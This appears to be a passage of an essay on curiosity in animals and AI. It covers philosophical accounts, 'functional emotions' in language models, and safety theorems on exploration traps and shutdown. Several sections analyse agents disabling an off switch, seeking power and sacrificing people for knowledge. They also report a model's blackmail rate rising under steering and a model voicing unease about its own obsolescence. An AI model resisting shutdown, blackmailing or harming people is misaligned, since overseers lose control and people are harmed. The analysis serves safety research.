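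These tests are easy to apply to an agent whose objective adds to its task reward a bonus of β for each bit of information gain. It will give up task reward for useless information, and its w is β. The lever agent will not give up any. For a language model, a researcher could make reading the unread report use up some of the steps the model has left for its task, after making sure that the report can't help. A model that read it anyway might only be following a habit from training, where reading files was usually a good idea. But a habit of opening files would not make it give up more steps for a report whose contents it was less able to predict.

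### What a curious creature wants

Philosophers disagree about what curiosity is a desire for. Nagel defends the traditional answer, that a curious creature wants knowledge. Insects are a difficulty for this view because they also seem to investigate. A lost bee flies in exploratory loops until it recognises where it is, but it presumably has no concept of knowledge.

Peter Carruthers avoids this by treating curiosity as directed at a question, building on work by the philosophers Dennis Whitcomb and Jane Friedman. The bee's question is where the hive is. That question picks out a set of possible places, and curiosity makes the bee act in ways that narrow them down. The bee has to represent places but not its own mind.

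Nagel raises two objections. First, Carruthers sometimes writes that a belief is enough to satisfy curiosity, but then a false answer would do as well as a true one, and an animal could end its curiosity by jumping to conclusions. Second, he treats curiosity as a reaction to something the animal fails to recognise, but rats that cross an electrified floor seem to be seeking out something unfamiliar rather than reacting to it. And an envelope you have promised not to open looks the same on the third day as on the first, but you may be more curious about it by then.

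She herself proposes that surprise is the reward for curiosity and knowledge is its purpose. She compares curiosity with thirst, and *Epistemic Goals and Values* (Grimm, 2008) makes the same comparison. Neurons in the forebrain detect changes in ion concentration, but the function of thirst is to keep the whole body hydrated. Similarly, an animal can feel surprise without having any concept of knowledge, and it will usually learn something by pursuing surprise.

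Both accounts resemble designs for artificial agents. An agent that seeks information gain and doesn't know whether its coin is fair or two-headed has a question in Carruthers's sense, because it represents two alternatives and acts to rule one out. Nagel's account is closer to prediction-error curiosity, so the noisy television is a possible objection to it. She argues that static doesn't surprise people, because they have no expectations about the next frame. But static does surprise a prediction-error agent, so her account needs a narrower kind of surprise, in which something violates an expectation the creature actually had. She also concedes that people sometimes get stuck flipping through channels.

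An agent that only counts its visits fits neither account well. It favors places with low counts, but it has no alternatives to choose between and no expectations.

### Does curiosity have to feel like anything?

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its role, meaning what causes it and how it affects behavior and other mental states. On this view, curiosity is any state with the right role, just as a clock is anything that keeps time, whether it contains springs or quartz. A machine would therefore be curious if a gap in its knowledge caused a state that made it investigate, competed with its other motives and faded when it found the answer.

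Critics reply that this leaves out what it feels like to want an answer. We could describe everything the state does without mentioning how it feels. They conclude that a machine could have a state that does everything curiosity does, yet feel nothing, and that such a machine would only be imitating curiosity.

Functionalists have two answers to this. The first is that something missing from a description isn't necessarily separate from the thing described. People described how water behaves for thousands of years without mentioning hydrogen, even though water was always H₂O. The second is that the feeling plays a role. Loewenstein thought curiosity was unpleasant, and creatures work to end unpleasant states. If that is all there is to the unpleasantness, a full account of curiosity's role will include it. A critic can still ask why a state with this role has to feel like anything, and functionalists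 and their critics have not settled that question for pain or colour either.

People also may not always feel their curiosity. Someone absorbed in a crossword for an hour may be curious about the answers the whole time without noticing any particular feeling. If we still call that person curious, then curiosity doesn't require a constant feeling, though the critic can reply that the person would have felt something if they had paid attention.

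Scientists can study what curiosity does without deciding whether it is felt. *Seeking motivation and reward*, a paper on how the brain organises the search for information, defines a reward as anything that sets off approach behaviour and reinforces it, with no reference to conscious experience. By that definition, a novelty bonus is a reward for a robot in the same sense that fresh bedding is for a rat. The definition is useful for predicting behaviour, but we can't use it to determine whether the robot enjoys anything.

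### Wanting an answer and enjoying it

Even in animals, being driven to get something and enjoying it are different processes, which the neuroscientist Kent Berridge calls "wanting" and "liking". Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar, much as human babies do. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in certain parts of the brain stopped seeking food and would have starved without help, but they licked their lips as usual when researchers put sugar in their mouths. Mice with unusually high dopamine went after sweet food more eagerly than other mice but showed no sign of enjoying it more.

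Curiosity seems to involve a lot of wanting. The dopamine neurons that Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka recorded responded to the prospect of information as well as water. Nagel describes a study in which people risked an electric shock to learn the answer to a trivia question or the secret of a magic trick, and took bigger risks when they were more curious. Hungry people also risked shocks for a snack, and both kinds of decision involved the same reward areas of the brain. These findings don't show that the answers gave people much pleasure. Most people have clicked on a headline they couldn't resist and then felt little when they read the article.

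Berridge puts "wanting" in quotation marks because it can occur without a conscious desire. A creature could therefore be drawn to information without enjoying it, and perhaps without being aware of the attraction. This makes it riskier to infer a feeling from a drive. If an agent has learned to assign a high value to an unfamiliar room, that estimate functions partly like wanting, because it steers the agent towards the room. The intrinsic reward that the agent then receives adjusts the estimate. The agent can behave this way without feeling pleasure at either stage.

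### Emotion-like states in language models

Language models raise the question in a different form, because they write about feelings. Researchers can also examine their internal activity. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, in which a character felt the emotion but the word itself did not appear. They averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions. This gave them a vector for each emotion, a pattern of activity they could look for elsewhere or add to the model as it ran.

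The vectors affected the model's preferences as well as recording the mood of a text. The researchers offered the model 64 activities in pairs and converted its choices into ratings like those used for chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to have lower ones (−0.74). Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

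Sofroniew and colleagues call these states "functional emotions" and write that they do not imply any subjective experience. The same vectors respond to the feelings of the user, story characters and the assistant that the model plays. They mostly reflect whichever emotion matters for the next few words, and the researchers found no sign of a mood that lasts through a conversation. The model could still reactivate the same emotion by drawing on earlier text, which might partly serve the same function as a lasting mood.

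Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think that even the term "functional emotions" goes too far. In their view, an emotion should interpret a situation flexibly and reorganise how the creature thinks, though it need not involve a body or conscious feeling. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act. They accept that the vectors have strong effects. In a simulated company, strengthening "desperate" and weakening "calm" raised the model's rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%, and the opposite change reduced it to zero. But they interpret this as a learned concept influencing the output, as any other part of the context would.

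Their standard is reasonable, but their argument that the model fails it is weaker. They argue that the model has a consistent vector for each emotion, whereas in the human brain the same emotion produces different activity on different occasions. But averaging 1,200 stories will produce one vector per emotion however much the stories vary, so the method can't show how consistent the underlying states are. They also say that, because the model's computation has a fixed structure, its attention doesn't narrow. However, what a language model attends to depends on its input, and adding a vector could change that too, though this would have to be measured.

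*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that a model can represent fear while attributing it to someone else, and that human writing already contains the relations between emotions that researchers find in models. It proposes that evidence that a model has its own emotion would have to vary with the model's history and circumstances in a way that concepts learned from human text don't fully explain.

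None of this is evidence about curiosity yet. Goldenberg and Gross list curiosity among the concepts in the Anthropic study, but the study's 171 words don't include "curious" or "interested". The closest are words such as "puzzled", "perplexed", "mystified" and "eager". A puzzled person may be curious, or may just want to give up.

The method would work for curiosity, however. Researchers could build a "curious" vector from stories, add it to an agent with a few steps to spare, and see whether the agent opened the unread report more often than the file of random characters. If it opened both more often than it did without the vector, the vector would be causing general activity. They could also measure the vector's activation without adding it to the agent. In an agent with functional curiosity, the activation should rise when the agent finds a gap in its knowledge and fall when it fills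 the gap, and both changes should be stronger for the agent's own gaps than for those of a character in a story. These results would be good evidence of a drive and would meet much of the standard in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, but they would not show that the agent felt anything.

Asking the model whether it feels curious is easier but less informative. Human writing is full of people who say they are curious, and a developer may have trained the model to present itself as curious. Sofroniew and colleagues asked their model how it felt about Anthropic withdrawing it from service. Before its training as an assistant, it wrote that it had no strong fear of being shut down. Afterwards, it wrote that if it had anything like continuous experience, there was something unsettling about becoming obsolete. Activity along the "brooding" vector had also increased, so the new answer corresponded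 to a change inside the model. But training had produced both the new answer and the internal change, and it is hard to say which answer, if either, reported a feeling.

Self-reports would be more informative if models could detect their own states. In October 2025, Anthropic researchers published evidence in the *Transformer Circuits Thread* that models sometimes can. They planted a concept in a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Under the best conditions, the most successful model detected and named the concept about a fifth of the time. If a model could do this reliably for a "curious" vector, its claim to be curious would tell us something about its internal state. Whether that state is felt would still depend on whether functionalists or their critics are right.

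## Consequences for the safety of AI systems

Curious behavior can be dangerous whether or not the agent feels curious. Engineers who reward novelty can reduce or remove that reward before they deploy the agent. If an agent learned to seek novelty without an explicit reward for it, they have no such reward to adjust and may not know about the tendency. The agent may also have learned it where mistakes did little harm. Burda and colleagues' agents could die thousands of times in *Montezuma's Revenge* and start again, but a robot that drives down a real staircase may be too damaged to try again.

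### Worlds with traps

Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other. The agent can then undo every mistake, so exploring can only waste time. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) drops this assumption and examines what happens to an agent that explores thoroughly.

Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that can't rule out any world whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. The agent is "strongly asymptotically optimal" if, in every such world, its prospects eventually become as good as its situation allows. This standard is lenient, because an agent stuck in a pit can meet it by eventually doing as well as is possible there. Even so, they prove that, with probability 1, such an agent is either destroyed or loses every recurring opportunity to destroy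 itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, since an agent with much power over the real world could normally find some way to destroy itself.

The proof assumes that the real world contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action that brings nearly the maximum reward forever. Suppose the house robot keeps coming across a door with a steep staircase behind it, but only ever drives through it ten times. A second world could be exactly like the real one except that an eleventh trip would bring maximum reward forever. Nothing the robot has seen rules out this second world. In that world, the robot would miss the best option forever, which contradicts the guarantee. So it has to make an eleventh trip, and by the same argument a twelfth, and so on without end.

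The argument works for anything a program could instruct the robot to do in a situation that keeps recurring. If each trip has at least a probability ε of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving n trips is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

which shrinks towards zero. With ε = 0.001, the robot has less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000 trips. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that only have to become optimal on average over time.

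The theorem gives no timescale for any of this, and no trained system has the guarantee it assumes. It applies to two theoretical agents, BayesExp and Inq, which explore when they expect to gain enough information. They explore less and less often but never stop permanently, and the same thing happens to them even if a heaven exists.

An agent that only maximises its expected reward can give up exploring. In an example from the paper, one lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 on every pull after that. There is a 50% chance that the date never comes. With γ = 0.9, and with values scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1, trying the second lever at the start is worth at least 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for ignoring it. But after a failed pull at step 100, the chance that the date never comes is 102/103, and another try is worth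 at most 0.455. The agent then stays with the first lever and never finds out whether the second one starts giving rewards.

Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never find out.

### Exploring more safely

Engineers can make exploration safer by penalising risk, letting the agent practise in a simulation, or allowing only actions that the agent can probably undo. A simulation teaches the agent to avoid only the traps that its designers thought to include. The third method is a constraint, and like the energy requirement in the corridor, it can keep an agent from discovering that an unfamiliar place is safe. It also relies on the agent to judge which actions it can undo, which is hardest in the places it knows least about.

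Another approach is to leave exploration to a more knowledgeable mentor. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that sometimes lets a mentor choose its actions. The more it expects to learn from the mentor's choices, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise, it maximises expected reward. They prove that the probability of handing over control falls to zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

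In a simulated 10 × 10 grid, the agent Mentee did better than its mentor and three agents that explored for themselves, including BayesExp and Inq. About one square in five held a trap, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random.

Mentee's curiosity determines when it asks the mentor for help, so it can gather information without testing dangerous options itself. Cohen and colleagues prefer this to a mentor who only steps in to stop dangerous actions, because a person who would never carry out some complicated and disastrous plan might still fail to recognise it as dangerous when an agent begins it. However, this approach makes only Mentee's exploration safe, and only if the mentor acts safely. Mentee could still misjudge an unfamiliar square and walk into a trap while looking for reward.

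### Why an agent might resist being switched off

An agent that keeps its options open has a reason to avoid traps, and it can treat being switched off as one. Suppose the house robot follows the maximum occupancy principle and has five actions available whenever it is on. Someone is about to switch it off for good, and it can either let them or disable the switch. With γ = 0.9, being on is again worth about 16.1, while being off is worth 0, the same as death.

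The robot weights each action by $e^{\gamma V'}$, as before, so the odds in favour of disabling the switch are

$$\frac{e^{0.9 \times 16.1}}{e^{0}} = 5^9 \approx 2 \text{ million to } 1$$

In general, the odds that a robot with n actions resists shutdown are $n^{\gamma/(1-\gamma)}$ to 1, so it resists more when it has more to do or looks further ahead. With five actions and γ = 0.5, the odds are only 5 to 1. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues write that their framework "implicitly incorporates a survival instinct", and here that instinct makes the robot resist the person trying to switch it off. It resists because its objective adds up future variety and counts none after shutdown.

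That second ingredient is a modelling choice. If the robot expects someone to switch it on again after k steps, being off is worth $\gamma^k V$, where V is the value of being on. Changing the assumption changes the odds a great deal:

| What the objective assumes about being off | Odds of disabling the switch |
|---|---|
| It lasts forever and offers no choices | About 2,000,000 to 1 |
| It lasts ten steps | About 12,500 to 1 |
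| It lasts one step | 4.3 to 1 |
| It is temporary, and steps spent off don't count | 1 to 1 |
| It lasts forever but earns as much entropy as ten equally likely actions | 1 to 512 |

Making shutdown temporary isn't enough to stop the robot from resisting it, because the robot still loses some variety while it is off. If its clock effectively stops during that time, it loses nothing and has no preference about being shut down. If the designer gives it too much credit for being off, it prefers being shut down and might try to bring that about. This resembles Kiefer's point about counting the disorder of a dead body.

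An agent that seeks information gain also has a reason to resist being switched off if it can't learn while it is off. Unlike the maximum occupancy robot's reason, this one fades when the agent has nothing left to learn, because being on is then worth no more to it than being off. In a world as complicated as ours, though, running out of things to learn could take a very long time.

The battery instruction by itself creates no such conflict. A robot that someone switches off on its dock still has a charged battery. It would have a reason to interfere only if being off might let the battery run down, or if its selection rule favoured staying active.

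### Most goals favour staying on

Agents that don't value options for their own sake may also avoid shutdown. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines how agents that act perfectly on a reward function would behave under most reward functions. It defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measures it by how much reward an agent could get from a state, averaged over many possible reward functions.

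Suppose a robot can stay in any of three rooms forever or let someone switch it off forever. It maximizes its long-run average reward, so it will choose whichever of these four endings has the highest reward. If we assign four different rewards to the endings in every possible order, being off has the highest reward in 6 of the 24 orders. In the other 18, the robot has a reason to avoid shutdown. With a thousand rooms, being off would be best in only about one order in a thousand. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this and conclude that such agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible".

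As with the maximum occupancy robot, the result depends on treating shutdown as terminal. The theorem implies that these agents tend not to stay in any one state forever, but they may still pass through it. A short pause doesn't change a long-run average, so the robot would have no reason to prevent one if it expected to come back with the same rooms available. It might try to prevent the pause if it expected the engineers to change it during that time.

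Counting every order equally is also a weak guide to what engineers will build, because they don't choose rewards at random. An engineer who wants the robot to accept shutdown can try to find one of the six orders that favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that it may be hard to specify rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Their proofs also cover only optimal behaviour in worlds with finitely many states, where the agent can see everything that matters.

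Later work relaxes the first of these limits. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the argument to many non-optimal agents, provided that changing their settings can redirect them towards different outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the theory to trained policies "insofar as" they optimise the reward they were trained on. An agent with a novelty-seeking habit left over from training may not meet that condition, and the theorem doesn't establish how such an agent would respond to an off switch.

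Burda and colleagues trained game-playing agents that learned to avoid dying because dying sent them back to the familiar start of the game. An agent that avoids returning to familiar places might therefore resist a restart, even if nobody had modelled the restart as an ending. Avoiding death in a video game is still very different from disabling a switch that a person is trying to use.

### Would a maximally curious AI protect people?

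When Elon Musk introduced his company xAI in 2023, he said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", according to Fortune (2023). In a statement quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), he argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would favour humanity because people are interesting, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He also preferred this approach to programming morality into an AI, which raises the question of whose morality to use.

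Musk defended the idea again in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that an AI must exist and be curious to understand the universe, and that it would want to see where humanity goes. He argued that an AI that destroyed people would gain a tiny number of extra robots or solar cells but lose all the information associated with humanity. He added that these were "only probabilities", and that he did not expect people to control something vastly more intelligent than they are.

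The argument about lost information is partly right. If an agent can learn a lot from something it can't replace, it has a reason not to destroy it, at least until it has finished learning. But this is only a reason to preserve the information, and an AI could do that while people suffered a great deal. Astral Codex Ten points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies rarely benefit from it. An AI might keep people in tanks, or make half of them miserable as a control group. It might also scan everyone and instead study simulations that use few resources.

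Soares objects that keeping people around is not the most efficient way to satisfy curiosity. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that it is not the most efficient way to discover truth either, since happy, free people take up land and energy that an AI could use to discover more.

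Musk compares people with rocks, but a maximiser would compare them with everything it could make from the same resources. When Patel raised this, Musk replied that many copies of the same robot would be less interesting than humanity. Patel answered that the AI could make a million different kinds of robot. Musk also noted that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have set up protected zones for them. However, people protect chimpanzees partly because they care about them, while under Musk's proposal curiosity alone would have to lead the AI to protect people.

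Interest also fades as an agent learns. Cohen and colleagues calculate how much an agent expects to learn from one more pull of a lever with an unknown chance of paying. The amount is roughly inversely proportional to the number of pulls so far, so the agent expects to learn about a tenth as much from the thousandth pull as from the hundredth. People are far more complicated than levers and keep changing, so they would stay informative for much longer. But an AI could still learn less from each year of watching them, and it would have no other reason to let them carry on.

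The kind of curiosity also affects what an AI finds interesting. An AI rewarded for prediction error might pay more attention to random static, which stays unpredictable, than to people. One rewarded for going to places it has rarely visited might leave for somewhere it has never been.

### Agents that want only knowledge

The closest formal model of a maximally curious AI is the knowledge-seeking agent, which the computer scientist Laurent Orseau introduced in 2011 and developed with Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains that such agents can focus solely on exploration because they don't have to balance it against collecting reward.

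The two main versions of the knowledge-seeking agent are the entropy-seeking agent, which chooses actions whose results it expects to find improbable, and the information-seeking agent, which maximises information gain. The two objectives coincide in a world without randomness, but in a random one the entropy-seeking agent runs into the noisy-television problem. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* reports that both agents eventually pursue knowledge as well as possible in worlds without randomness.

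These theorems concern ideal agents with unlimited computing power, but they help make Musk's proposal precise. The information-seeking version suits his proposal better because it avoids the problem of static. An agent using it would try to avoid destroying itself while it still had much to learn. But its objective has no term for anyone's welfare, so it would value people only as a source of evidence. Agents of both versions maximise what they learn by some finite time. On its last step, such an agent would have no reason to avoid a destructive experiment if that taught it the most.

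### What trained systems add

Even if maximal curiosity were safe, developers would still have to instil it. Astral Codex Ten argues that rewarding an AI for curious behaviour could produce many different motives. An AI might explore ruins and distant moons in training because it wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it might empty the solar system to make the answer easy to know. The essay recommends first building AIs that follow orders. People could then order an AI to be curious and tell it to stop if that went badly.

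Musk's own chatbot, Grok, offers some evidence about this difficulty. *If Anyone Builds It* describes how Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations in 2025, after xAI instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please and too easy to manipulate, and xAI later had to tell it not to look up his opinions on controversial topics.

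This is good evidence that asking a model to seek the truth doesn't reliably make it do so. It is little evidence about how a truly curious AI would treat people, because a chatbot that gives in to its users isn't acting out of curiosity. The agents that overlooked complete solutions in their own folders weren't dangerously curious either. A more relevant experiment would train an agent to seek information in a simulated world with other creatures, let it watch them, confine them or take them apart, and record what it did once it could predict them well.
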